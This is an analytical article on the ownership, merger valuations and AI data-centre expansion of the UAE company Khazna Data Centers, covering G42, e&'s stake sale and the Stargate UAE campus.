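# Khazna Data Centers and the merger of the G42 and Etisalat data centres

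## Khazna and its owners before the merger

Khazna Data Centers is a United Arab Emirates (UAE) company that builds and leases out data centres. In October 2021 the artificial intelligence (AI) group G42 and the telecom operator Etisalat agreed to pool their UAE data centres in Khazna, with G42 taking 60% and Etisalat 40%. AI chips use a lot of electricity and need constant cooling, so the owners of a country's large data centres influence how much AI computing it can host and how soon.

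### What a wholesale data centre sells

Khazna is in effect a landlord. It builds the data centre and supplies heavy electrical power, cooling and security, and tenants bring their own computers. A "wholesale" provider leases out whole halls, rather than the single cabinet a small firm might rent from a retail provider. Gulf Data Hub, Khazna's closest rival in the UAE, wants customers for its next buildings around the Gulf to lease at least 1 megawatt (MW), according to S&P Global (2025). Large companies and government bodies qualify, but Gulf Data Hub mainly wants hyperscalers, the companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle that run cloud computing at very large scale.

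Hyperscalers often build their own data centres, but they rent when they need space sooner than they could build it. Barakat (2025), writing for 451 Research, thought Khazna well placed to meet that demand. Some of Khazna's tenants are themselves data-centre companies. Equinix, an American operator, leases space from Khazna in Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

Data centre capacity is measured in megawatts because the power supply limits how many computers a hall can run. It also determines how much cooling the hall needs, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Floor area is a poor guide to either. AUH6, a site that Khazna opened in Abu Dhabi in 2024, can supply 31.8 MW to tenants' computers. Barakat put the average draw of a rack (the cabinet that holds a stack of servers) in Khazna's Abu Dhabi buildings at about 8 kilowatts, and the most that AUH6 can support at 17.5 kilowatts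 per rack. The site's 31.8 MW would run nearly 4,000 racks at the average draw, but only about 1,800 at the maximum.

A data centre's capacity in megawatts may count only the power that reaches the computers, which the industry calls IT load, or it may include the power for cooling and everything else on the site. It may also cover buildings that do not exist yet. When G42 and Etisalat announced their merger, The Tech Capital reported an IT load of 40 MW for Khazna's three existing sites and 300 MW of "planned capacity" for the combined company. Data Center Dynamics reported the same 300 MW without the word "planned", so its readers could easily have thought that capacity was already operating.

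Owning a data centre building, owning the chips inside it and running a cloud service are different businesses. The landlord collects rent for space and power. The chip owner buys the chips and decides what work they do. The cloud operator supplies the software through which customers rent computing time, and decides who gets an account. A hyperscaler in its own building does all three, but in a Khazna building it rents the space and power from Khazna. One cannot tell from Khazna's 40 MW how many AI chips its halls held in 2021, or who owned them.

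### G42 and Etisalat in 2021

G42 (Group 42) was founded in 2018. By the time of the merger it was selling AI and cloud computing to government, healthcare, finance and the oil and gas industry. It owned a supercomputer, Artemis, which G42 said it used in an Abu Dhabi Department of Health project to decode the genomes of the emirate's population. During the COVID-19 pandemic it ran testing programmes and phase 3 trials of a vaccine. It also had a joint venture with the state oil company, Adnoc, in which Adnoc held 60%, according to Khan in *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*. G42 therefore already had chips and a cloud business before it had Khazna, which added a business in data centre buildings.

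G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser since 2016. He is a son of the country's founder and a brother of Mohamed bin Zayed, its president since 2022. In 2023, after the merger agreement, Sheikh Tahnoun became deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign wealth fund. He now also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI.

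People often call G42 "state-linked", which is accurate in two limited senses. Its chairman holds high state office, and the government of Abu Dhabi has owned part of it since late 2020, when Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investment company, took a 13.5% stake. Neither fact makes G42 majority state-owned. It is private and publishes no full list of its shareholders, so outsiders cannot say how much of the rest belongs to public bodies, members of the ruling family or anyone else.

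Etisalat is more clearly state-owned, though by the UAE's federal government and not the emirate of Abu Dhabi. It is listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange, and the federal sovereign wealth fund, the Emirates Investment Authority, owns 60% of its shares. Etisalat was a far larger and older business than Khazna, with operations from Morocco to Pakistan. For 2020 Etisalat Group reported 154 million subscribers, revenue of AED 51.7 billion (about $14 billion) and a net profit of AED 9.0 billion.

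Data Center Dynamics, in its report on the merger, recounted earlier accusations of surveillance against both partners. G42 had been the only registered shareholder of ToTok, a messaging app that the *New York Times* described as a spying tool of the UAE government. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, had earlier run Pegasus, a company with ties to state surveillance that later appeared to be part of G42 under another name. The company denied having links to the government or being a state hacking operation. In 2009, Etisalat had sent BlackBerry users in the UAE an update that turned out to be spyware. This history matters particularly for a data-centre landlord, because foreign tenants have to trust it with physical access to their machines.

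### Mubadala, du and the sale of 2020

Khazna began in 2012 with money from Mubadala, which held a majority of the company and owned the land under its buildings, according to Barakat. Mubadala held its shares through an intermediate company, Technology Holding Company. Several reports on Khazna's later history mention Technology Holding as a buyer without explaining who owned it. Gulf News reported in 2013 that Mubadala was Technology Holding's sole shareholder and that Technology Holding owned all of Khazna. In September 2020 Gulf News still described Technology Holding as part of Mubadala.

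The first outside shareholder was du, the UAE's second telecom operator, which bought 10% in June 2013. Zawya (2013) reported that du committed to pay at most AED 57.5 million ($15.7 million), with the amount depending on what Khazna needed for construction. In return, du could appoint one director. Mubadala owned about a fifth of du at the time, so the two companies were already connected.

By September 2020 du's stake, held through a subsidiary, had grown to 26%. Khazna then had two sites, at Meydan in Dubai and Masdar City in Abu Dhabi, with a combined IT load of a little over 28 MW. On 8 September du's board approved the sale of the whole stake to Technology Holding, according to Capacity, and a week later du announced the price, AED 800 million in cash. In a stock exchange filing, du explained the sale by saying its policy was to develop data centres either as full owner or through commercial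 partnerships. TechChannel News' *Capital gains help du to register 116% profit growth in third quarter* put the gain from the sale at AED 519 million, out of a quarterly net profit of AED 824 million. Without the gain, du's profit would have fallen by a fifth.

State bodies were on both sides of this sale. Mubadala wholly owned the buyer. Khan's *Du signs Dh800m data centre stake sale deal with Technology Holding Company* reports that the Emirates Investment Authority held 50.12% of the seller, du, and Mubadala another 10.06%. The Emirates Investment Authority is also the majority owner of Etisalat. The federal government thus gave up its interest in Khazna through du in 2020 and agreed to acquire a larger one through Etisalat in 2021.

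The AED 800 million price for du's 26% stake in Khazna covered du's interest in shareholder loans as well as its shares. A shareholder loan is money that an owner has lent to the company and expects to get back, and a buyer pays for that claim separately from the shares. The reports on the sale do not split the price between the two, so dividing AED 800 million by 26%, which gives about AED 3.1 billion, is not a reliable way to value the whole company. Two months later, Mubadala was carrying the whole of Khazna in its books at AED 2.5 billion. That figure is an accounting value rather than a cash price, so it does not show how much of the AED 800 million went on the loans, but it is far enough below AED 3.1 billion to make the higher figure an unsafe starting point for judging what Khazna fetched later.

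### How G42 came to own Khazna

The sale of du's stake gave Mubadala full ownership of Khazna. On 2 November 2020, less than eight weeks after du's board approved that sale, Mubadala announced in a statement carried by Zawya that it would transfer Khazna and Injazat, an IT services company it also owned, to G42 in exchange for a minority stake in G42. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, presented the swap as a way to invest in next-generation technology companies, while G42 expected the two businesses to help its cloud services grow faster.

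The announcement omitted the size of the stake and a value for Khazna. Both appear in the audited 2021 accounts of Mamoura Diversified Global Holding, a Mubadala subsidiary (*Board of Directors’ Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*). During 2020 Mubadala's board approved a plan to exchange Khazna and Injazat for 13.5% of G42. Mamoura bought du's 26% of Khazna before that exchange, and on 12 November it agreed to sell 100% of both companies to G42. The sequence suggests that Mubadala bought du out so that it could trade the whole of Khazna, although the accounts do not give this as the reason.

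| Date | Who owned Khazna |
|---|---|
| 2012 to June 2013 | Mubadala, through Technology Holding (100% when du bought in) |
| From June 2013 | Mubadala 90%, du 10% |
| By September 2020 | Mubadala 74%, du 26% |
| After du's sale in September 2020 | Mubadala 100% |
| From late 2020 to the merger | G42 100% |

No cash changed hands in the swap as Mamoura described it, so every value attached to it is an estimate. Mamoura valued its 13.5% of G42 at AED 4,298 million, which would make the whole of G42, including Khazna and Injazat, worth about AED 31.8 billion ($8.7 billion). It had carried Khazna at AED 2,534 million (about $690 million) and recorded a loss of AED 29 million on its disposal. It recorded a gain of AED 1,755 million on Injazat, for a net gain of AED 1,726 million on the swap. The book values of the two companies plus the reported net gain come to AED 4,702 million, which is AED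 404 million more than the stated value of the G42 shares, and the note on the transaction contains no explanation for the difference. Roughly AED 2.5 billion is a reasonable but uncertain estimate of Khazna's value at the end of 2020.

The same accounts show that G42 already owned Khazna when the merger came, a point on which the trade press disagreed. The Tech Capital correctly reported in October 2021 that G42 had acquired the company in November 2020, but it named du's parent company as a seller alongside Mubadala, when du had already sold its stake in September. Data Center Dynamics wrote, also in October 2021, that Mubadala "currently" owned Khazna. But the article also quoted Xiao, G42's chief executive, calling Khazna "our data center business", which he is unlikely to have said of a company G42 did not own. Years later, in a report on Etisalat's exit, Data Center Dynamics dated G42's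 acquisition to 2022, the year the merger closed.

Mamoura's accounts make either of the later dates unlikely. They list Khazna among the businesses the group disposed of during 2020 and include its profits only up to the disposal. They give no separate completion date, so G42's takeover can be dated only to between the agreement of 12 November and the end of that year.

G42 therefore entered the talks with Etisalat as Khazna's sole owner. Mubadala still held 13.5% of G42, which may be how the mistake arose. Mamoura judged that this holding, together with the shareholder agreement, gave it "significant influence" over the group, an accounting term for the power to take part in a company's decisions without controlling them.

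## The terms of the 2022 merger and Etisalat's exit in 2025

### Pooling twelve data centres

G42 and Etisalat signed a binding agreement on 20 October 2021 to combine twelve UAE data centres in a joint venture under the Khazna name, with G42 holding 60% and Etisalat 40%. The companies did not disclose how many of the twelve each contributed. Khazna had three sites at the time, so if G42 contributed nothing else, the other nine came from Etisalat.

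Etisalat and G42 combined their data centres but kept their own customers. In Khazna's *Etisalat Group and G42 join forces to establish UAE's largest data center* (2021), they said the venture would not change either side's client relationships or commercial position. This meant Etisalat could keep selling hosting to its business customers, in space it now rented from Khazna, and could compete with G42 for the same contracts. Salvador Anglada, Etisalat's chief business officer, expected the larger company to appeal to global hyperscalers.

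The deal still needed final documents and regulatory approval. It closed on 29 April 2022, and the companies announced the closing in June. Hassan Alnaqbi, who was Khazna's chief executive when they signed, remained in the post. Etisalat renamed itself e& in 2022.

Two errors in press coverage of the closing still cause confusion. e&'s accounts put its holding at 40%, but one report reversed the split and gave it 60%. Mubasher's *e&, G42 complete transaction to combine data centres* had the split right but said that e& would consolidate the data centres in its financial statements, which it never did.

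e&'s 40% stake gave it influence over Khazna but not control, so it treated Khazna as an "associate" and used the equity method. Under this method, the investor records its stake as a single figure, starting at cost. Each year it adds its share of the associate's profit, or subtracts its share of a loss, and deducts any dividends it receives. A company that controls a business consolidates it instead, adding all of the business's revenue, assets and debts to its own, line by line, even if it owns only 60% of the shares.

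e&'s accounts therefore do not give Khazna's revenue or debt, but they do give totals for all the associates together. In 2022 the associates other than Mobily, a Saudi telecom operator, lost about AED 270 million in total. These included a newly launched bank and a Sri Lankan mobile operator as well as Khazna, so the loss does not show how Khazna performed.

### What e& put in and what it got

After signing, e& classified the data centres it would contribute as "held for sale", meaning assets that a company expects to part with soon. A company records such assets at their existing book value or their expected sale price minus selling costs, whichever is lower, so this entry would not show whether e&'s data centres were worth far more than it had spent on them.

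e&'s *Report and consolidated financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2022* lists the original cost of this property as AED 691 million, or AED 655 million (about $178 million) after AED 36 million of depreciation. A third of the original cost, AED 227 million, was for facilities still under construction. The balance sheet in e&'s *Report and consolidated financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2021* lists total assets held for sale of AED 710 million, and the note on them does not explain the AED 55 million difference.

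In return e& received a stake that it recorded at AED 2,938 million ($800 million), about four and a half times the book value of the property. Part of the gap arises because book value is what the owner spent, less depreciation, and excludes whatever a buyer might pay for power connections, a good location or existing tenants. Undervalued land may also explain some of it. Only AED 16 million of the AED 691 million was land and buildings, and e& values all the land granted to it by the federal government at a total of one dirham in its accounts. The accounts do not show whether any of the data centres stood on such land.

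e& may also have contributed more than the held-for-sale property. e&'s *Review reports and condensed consolidated interim financial information* (2022), which covers the six months in which the merger closed, records property disposals with a book value of AED 854 million, against AED 43 million in all of 2021. Nearly all of the property was land and buildings, and e& received only AED 67 million in cash for property in 2022. The company does not connect these disposals with Khazna, and they may be unrelated. If they were part of the contribution, the stake was worth about twice the book value of what e& gave up, rather than four and a half times.

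e& gives no method for arriving at AED 2,938 million, but another line in the 2022 accounts offers a clue. That year the value of its associates included, for the first time, AED 1,152 million of "purchase price allocation adjustments", meaning value above e&'s share of the net assets in the associates' own books. The only associates that e& added in 2022 were Khazna and Wio Bank, a start-up that e& had funded with cash and that was unlikely to carry much of a premium. Most of the AED 1,152 million therefore probably belongs to Khazna. On that reading, well over a third of the stake's recorded value rested on a judgement about what the business was worth beyond its recorded assets.

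If 40% of Khazna was worth AED 2,938 million, the whole company was worth about AED 7.3 billion ($2 billion) and G42's 60% about AED 4.4 billion. Mubadala had carried Khazna on its books at AED 2.5 billion in late 2020, before Etisalat's data centres were added. Either G42's part of the business had gained some 70% in value in a year and a half, or G42 contributed other assets besides the Khazna business it had acquired from Mubadala, or one of the two valuations was substantially wrong.

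### Whether cash changed hands in 2022

e& seems to have paid for its stake entirely in data centres. It recorded AED 3,577 million of additions to its associates in 2022, which is the AED 2,938 million for Khazna plus AED 639 million for Wio Bank. The cash-flow statement has a single payment for an interest in an associate, and it is the AED 639 million. Kumar (2025), in *UAE telco e& earns $1bn from Khazna stake sale*, wrote that e& "bought" its 40% in 2022, which is true only in a loose sense. Reddy, reporting e&'s later stock exchange disclosure for the newspaper *Aletihad*, described the exchange more exactly: e& contributed its UAE data centres and received the shares.

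The cash-flow statement also does not identify any payment from G42 to e&. A small balancing payment, or one due later, could be included in a larger line item, and e& does not rule this out.

It is less clear how e& accounted for the gain from the merger. Exchanging property with a book value of about AED 0.7 billion for a stake recorded at AED 2.9 billion would ordinarily produce a gain of up to AED 2.2 billion, but e& identifies no such gain in either set of 2022 accounts. When it sold the stake in 2025, it recorded the gain on the sale under "finance and other income". In 2022, the "other income" within that line was only AED 384 million for the full year, and e&'s profit for the half-year of the merger rose by 2.5%. The company may have offset a gain against charges elsewhere or deferred part of it.

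Accounting standards conflict on how much gain an investor should recognise when it contributes assets to its own associate, which allows some discretion here. e&'s 2025 accounts still listed amendments intended to resolve the conflict as "deferred indefinitely". It is unclear how e& accounted for the gain.

### The sale to G42

On 25 February 2025, e& told the Abu Dhabi stock exchange that it had agreed to sell its entire 40% stake in Khazna to G42. The sale closed on 26 March. According to e&'s *Review reports and interim condensed consolidated financial statements* (2025), the company received AED 8.0 billion ($2.2 billion) in cash and made a gain of AED 5.1 billion ($1.4 billion) before royalty and tax. The gain was more than half of e&'s profit before royalty and tax for the quarter.

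Subtracting the gain from the sale price gives a book value for the stake of about AED 2.9 billion on the day of the sale, almost the same as in 2022. Khazna's profits had therefore added almost nothing to the stake's book value in three years, unless Khazna paid them out as dividends. Apart from any such dividends, e& made its return by selling the stake.

The price of AED 8.0 billion for 40% implies a value of about AED 20 billion ($5.5 billion) for all of Khazna, about 2.7 times the figure just under three years earlier, in 2022.

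| Date | Source of the value | Amount | Implied value of all of Khazna |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Book value in the accounts of Mubadala's subsidiary Mamoura, before Etisalat's data centres joined | AED 2.5 billion for 100% | AED 2.5 billion |
| 29 April 2022 | e&'s book entry for shares it received in exchange for data centres | AED 2.9 billion for 40% | AED 7.3 billion |
| 26 March 2025 | Cash price that G42 paid | AED 8.0 billion for 40% | AED 20.0 billion |

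The last column is only a rough estimate. It treats every share as equally valuable, although shares that carry control usually sell for more. It also measures the owners' interest after debt, not the value of the buildings. Khazna kept building after 2022, so the rise since then may not come entirely from a higher valuation of the same assets.

### How much of the gain went to the state

Telecom operators in the UAE pay the federal government a royalty as well as corporate tax. For 2024 to 2026, the royalty is 38% of UAE profit, and corporate tax is 9% of what remains. On a gain of AED 5.1 billion, the royalty is AED 1.94 billion, and the tax on the remaining AED 3.16 billion is AED 0.28 billion. Together they total about AED 2.2 billion ($605 million), or 44% of the gain, leaving e& with roughly AED 2.9 billion.

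e&'s results for the quarter bear this out. Its royalty charge was AED 1.93 billion higher than a year earlier and its UAE corporate tax AED 0.28 billion higher. Operating profit from its UAE telecom business had barely changed, so nearly all of the increase must come from Khazna.

e& reported in its *Earnings Release* (2025) that net profit would have risen 19.1% without the Khazna transaction. Net profit was AED 2.33 billion the previous year, so it would have reached AED 2.77 billion, compared with the actual AED 5.35 billion. The transaction therefore added about AED 2.6 billion net, some AED 0.3 billion less than the rates imply. e& does not explain the shortfall. The royalty and tax charges rose by almost exactly the expected amounts, so the difference probably comes from another item that e& counts as part of the transaction, such as sale costs.

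None of this reached the treasury immediately, because e& has five months after the end of the financial year to pay. It was probably still extra money for the government, because in the first quarter of 2024 e& was already accruing royalty and corporate tax at a rate of about AED 6.2 billion a year, above the combined minimum of AED 5.7 billion set by the rules. If e& had been below that minimum, part of the Khazna money would only have made up the shortfall.

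The federal government also owns 60% of e&'s shares, which gives it an interest of about AED 1.7 billion in the AED 2.9 billion that e& kept. With the royalty and tax added, more than three-quarters of the gain belonged to the federal state, directly or through its shares.

### Why e& sold, and what it kept

e& gave two reasons for selling: to reduce its debt and to concentrate on its core business. Its actions fit both. In the first week of April it used the proceeds to repay about AED 7 billion of borrowing that was due within a year, roughly a tenth of its total debt of AED 68.6 billion. That is more than e& will keep from the sale, because about AED 2.2 billion of the AED 8.0 billion has to go to the government later. As for the core business, by 2 April e& had also completed the purchase of SBB, a Serbian operator, for €825 million.

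e& no longer owns any part of Khazna, but Reddy reported that it would remain a major tenant. It probably rents some of the same halls that it contributed in 2022. Khazna (2025) said the two companies would continue to work together on connectivity and digital infrastructure.

e&'s leases with Khazna matter when judging the price of the shares, because a landlord is worth more when a large tenant has signed a long lease at a high rent. If the terms are generous to Khazna, part of the AED 8.0 billion is in effect money that e& will hand back as rent. Neither company has published the leases.

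### MGX and Silver Lake

MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI investment company, and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, became shareholders in Khazna as e& left. w.media's *Khazna Data Centers welcomes new investors as e& exits* (2025) reported in early March that Khazna had signed a definitive agreement with them. Khazna confirmed both as minority shareholders on 26 March, the day e&'s sale closed.

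MGX and Silver Lake did not disclose the size of their stakes, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna Data Centers confirms fresh funding from MGX and Silver Lake*. Silver Lake's website gives the year of its Khazna investment and the strategies that hold it, but no percentage or amount. G42 remained the majority shareholder, so MGX and Silver Lake together must hold less than half.

It is also unclear whether the two newcomers bought existing shares from G42 or new shares from Khazna. If G42 sold them part of the 40% it acquired from e&, their money helped G42 pay for that stake. If Khazna issued new shares, the money went into the company and could pay for construction. Data Center Dynamics' headline mentioned "fresh funding", which suggests new shares, but Khazna's statement only welcomed the two as shareholders. e& named both G42 and Khazna's holding company as parties to its sale,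 which would fit either arrangement.

### Whether AED 20 billion was a market price

A sale price is good evidence of market value when buyer and seller are independent and each seeks the best terms. That is doubtful here. The federal government owns most of the seller, and the government's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun, chairs the buyer. He also chairs MGX, one of the two new investors, according to Middle East AI News' *Khazna welcomes MGX & Silverlake as e& makes $2.2 billion exit*.

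Several facts suggest the price was not arbitrary. e& is a listed company, and investors other than the federal government own 40% of it. Too low a price would have cost them money and reduced the royalty, while too high a price would have cost G42's other shareholders, who include Mubadala. The federal government and the emirate of Abu Dhabi also have separate budgets, so it matters to each which side of the deal gets the money.

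But those are only reasons for the parties to have been careful. e&'s note on the sale mentions no auction, rival bid or independent valuation. Hatem Dowidar, its chief executive, called the valuation "lucrative", and the earnings release referred to a lucrative "multiple" (the ratio of price to earnings or a similar measure). e& did not give the multiple, and without Khazna's earnings outsiders cannot calculate it or compare it with the multiples at which other data-centre companies sell.

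The AED 8.0 billion figure reliably records what G42 paid. The AED 20 billion valuation is less reliable because it is extrapolated from a price that connected parties agreed. The 2.7-fold rise is less reliable still because it starts from a book entry for which no cash appears to have changed hands. Khazna very probably became more valuable between 2022 and 2025, but these figures are not enough to establish by how much, or whether G42 paid too much or too little.

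Silver Lake is the nearest thing to an outside check on Khazna's valuation, because it invests other people's money for profit and had to accept some valuation to buy in. But MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* reports that Silver Lake was already a minority shareholder in G42. It therefore already owned a small part of Khazna indirectly, and stood to gain if G42's largest data-centre asset came to look more valuable. It would also have known G42 better than an outsider, which makes its willingness to invest more somewhat reassuring. Neither Silver Lake nor Khazna has published the price Silver Lake paid per share, which would be the most useful figure to compare with the AED 20 billion.

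## How Khazna expanded to supply AI computing

### Khazna's growth since 2022

Khazna grew much larger between the merger's closing in 2022 and e&'s sale of its stake in 2025, but published figures disagree on how much. In June 2022 it had 12 data centres, with 13 under construction and three in planning. Middle East AI News reports a target of over 300 MW for all 28 by the end of 2023.

Khazna seems to have missed that target. In mid-2024, Zawya's *UAE's Khazna to build 30MW data centre in Abu Dhabi* still reported 12 operating data centres and described the 300 MW as planned. By October 2024, chief executive Hassan Alnaqbi was claiming 360 MW, and The National's *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre* (2024) reported 24 live sites and eight under construction. Khazna may have opened a dozen sites within months, or the Zawya article may have repeated old numbers.

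The figures for 2025 conflict more seriously. In October, Khazna's chief technology officer, Abdulmajeed Harmoodi, put operating capacity at about 250 MW, with another 400 MW under construction. Zawya's *Khazna Data Centres hits 650MW operational capacity in UAE* added the two together in its headline, and MENA Tech's *UAE’s Khazna enters Saudi market with first 200MW hyperscale site* then reported nearly 650 MW in active data centres. Barakat, also writing in October, reported over 360 MW across 25 operating facilities. Data Center Dynamics had reported 30 facilities early that year, so the sources may be counting buildings on shared sites differently.

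Harmoodi may have counted only IT load, while the 360 MW figure covered whole sites. The ratio of 1.44 between them would be believable for a hot country, but neither source says what its figure includes.

The UAE's data centres together had 476 MW in operation in 2026, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026), so Khazna alone cannot have been running 650 MW a year earlier. In September 2025 Khazna claimed 73% of the UAE market. That share of 476 MW is about 350 MW, close to Barakat's figure, though the share and the total come from different years and may measure different things.

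| Date | Operating | Under construction | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12 sites | 13 sites | 3 more sites; over 300 MW in total by end of 2023 |
| Mid-2024 | 12 sites | Not given | 300 MW in total; 12 more sites within two years |
| October 2024 | 24 sites, 360 MW | 8 sites | 850 MW in total by 2029 |
| October 2025, Harmoodi | About 250 MW | About 400 MW | Over 1,000 MW more by 2030 |
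| October 2025, Barakat | 25 sites, over 360 MW | 100 MW at Ajman | Not given |

Khazna's recent projects have also slipped behind schedule. It planned to open a 30 MW data centre at Mafraq in Abu Dhabi by mid-2026. In April 2025, MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* gave a date of December 2026 for AUH4, which is evidently the same building, and August 2026 for AUH8 in Masdar City. Together they will add 60 MW.

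The longest delay is at QAJ1, the 100 MW AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman. When Khazna announced it in October 2024, The National reported that it would open by the third quarter of 2025. Khazna now expects to finish only the first phase in December 2026. That phase has a capacity of 30 MW, according to Jain's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*.

### What AI work changes in a data centre

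AI data centres differ from Khazna's older buildings mainly in how much power and cooling each rack needs. AUH6 supports at most 17.5 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia builds its GB300 AI chips, the type chosen for the Abu Dhabi campus, into racks of 72. Each chip and its share of the other electronics draw roughly 2 kilowatts, so a full rack draws about 140 kilowatts, eight times AUH6's maximum. Ajman will have 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Each hall could power more than 600 racks at the 8 kilowatts typical of Khazna's Abu Dhabi sites, but only about 35 of these AI racks.

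Fans cannot blow enough air through a 140-kilowatt rack to keep it cool. Liquid absorbs far more heat than the same volume of air, so engineers pipe it to metal plates on the chips. Khazna plans liquid cooling at Ajman. The Uptime Institute, which rates data centres for reliability, certified the Ajman design in February 2026, according to its *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents*. The certificate does not cover the finished building. AUH4 and AUH8 will use "adiabatic free cooling", which cools outside air by evaporating water into it.

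Larger sites also suit AI because the thousands of chips that train one model constantly exchange data, which is faster and cheaper when they are close together. Ajman will have about three times the capacity of AUH6. Khazna is designing AI clusters of up to 250 MW per site and future halls of up to 50 MW, according to Inc. Arabia's *Playing The Long Game*. A 50 MW hall would use half as much power as the whole Ajman site.

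A site that large needs its own electricity arrangements. The UAE's energy minister and the head of the utility EtihadWE attended the announcement of the Ajman project. G42 has said that nuclear, solar and gas plants will power the far larger Abu Dhabi campus, according to Maccioni.

*Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Chambers, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that UAE data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly 2% of national electricity. That implies a national total of about 150 terawatt-hours. A campus drawing 5 gigawatts around the clock would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, or 29% of that total. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives a similar figure, a quarter of current demand.

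Customers also want AI capacity quickly, because the chips are expensive and newer ones soon outperform them. Khazna therefore uses modular designs, in which factories make large sections of the power and cooling systems while builders are working on the site. w.media's *Khazna expands footprint with two new data centers in Abu Dhabi* reports this approach at AUH4 and AUH8.

Judging by the Ajman site, modular design does not guarantee fast construction. In its account of the announcement, EtihadWE said the whole site would take 15 months to build. If the first phase opens in December 2026, that phase alone will have taken about 26 months.

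### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

Khazna's largest project is part of the UAE-US AI Campus, which the presidents of the two countries unveiled in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The plan was for 5 GW on one site, about fourteen times the 360 MW that Khazna said it had. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 led a consortium with American partners, and the first phase was to be 1 GW. That phase is Stargate UAE, part of OpenAI's programme of very large data centres.

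According to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a statement on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, G42 builds the Stargate UAE cluster, and OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the security and networking equipment. The statement also names the Japanese investor SoftBank as a partner but doesn't specify its task.

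Khazna carries out G42's part. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) names it as the developer, which means it designs the buildings, orders the equipment and manages construction. It probably also becomes the landlord, as it is everywhere else, but the partners have not said who owns the buildings or who pays rent to whom. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large AI data centres, lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. If so, Khazna, a G42 company, provides the building, G42 itself provides the computers, and OpenAI pays to use both.

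Alnaqbi said in October 2025 that the cluster would have five phases and that Khazna aimed to finish all of them within three years. That month, Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE* reported that nothing beyond the first 200 MW had a confirmed completion date, so the three years are best read as an ambition. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, earlier than Khazna's goal. But its newest satellite image, from November 2025, showed only two partly built buildings and no clear sign of work on others.

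In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, expected the first 200 MW to be completed in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. By September 2026 Khazna was planning for the fourth quarter, according to a Bloomberg report published in Arabic as Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). According to the same report, the campus had apparently stopped using the name "Stargate" for this phase, and OpenAI had cut back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad.

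On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI listed 0 MW in operation and projected that both buildings would be running on 1 December. It had no recent view of the site, so the zero means only that it knew of no opening. *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), a newswire article published by IT Business Net the day before, still described the 200 MW as due that year. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE's embassy in Washington, gives a much higher figure for the campus, 500 MW during 2026, but does not explain where the extra 300 MW would come from.

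The other 4 GW had no confirmed tenants when G42 last described it in detail. In October 2025 a G42 executive, Talal Al Kaissi, spoke of "deep discussions" with American hyperscalers. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) named Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD among the companies in advanced talks.

### How many chips 200 MW can run

Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW will provide as much computing power as 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The site will hold far fewer chips than that because it will use the faster GB300. According to Epoch AI's figures, a GB300 performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 2.5 times as many as an H100, which implies about 100,000 chips.

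Those chips would share 200,000 kilowatts, or 2 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the processors, memory and networking around it. At 72 chips per rack, they would fill about 1,400 racks.

The answer depends on the assumptions that all 200 MW reaches the computers, every hall is full, and every chip is a GB300. Epoch AI treats the 200 MW as power for computers. If it also had to cover cooling, and the whole site used 1.3 times as much power as its computers, it could power only about 77,000 chips.

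Chips could also run short before power does. In November 2025 the US authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, which would use about 70 MW, roughly a third of the first phase's power. The UAE embassy says the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026, but doesn't say how many chips were in it.

Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will provide 2.02 million H100-equivalents, which is eight times the first phase's computing from five times its power. It evidently expects the later buildings to hold newer, more efficient chips.

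### Who pays for construction

In 2024 Alnaqbi put Khazna's average construction cost at $8 million to $12 million per megawatt. At that rate the buildings for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would cost $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the same 200 MW, including computers, at $7.6 billion. The buildings would then account for a fifth to a third of the total, and perhaps more if liquid cooling and dense power supplies have raised Khazna's costs since 2024. Most of the money goes on computers, which Khazna does not normally buy.

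In September 2025 Khazna secured a $2.62 billion credit facility for up to ten years, arranged by Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and First Abu Dhabi Bank. According to MEED's *Khazna secures $2.62bn for UAE data centre projects*, the money will support two new data centres in Abu Dhabi, one in Dubai and the one in Ajman. If the two in Abu Dhabi are AUH4 and AUH8, they and the Ajman centre total 160 MW and would cost $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion at Alnaqbi's rate. That would leave at least $700 million for Dubai and other projects. A credit facility is a limit on borrowing, so Khazna may not have drawn all of it.

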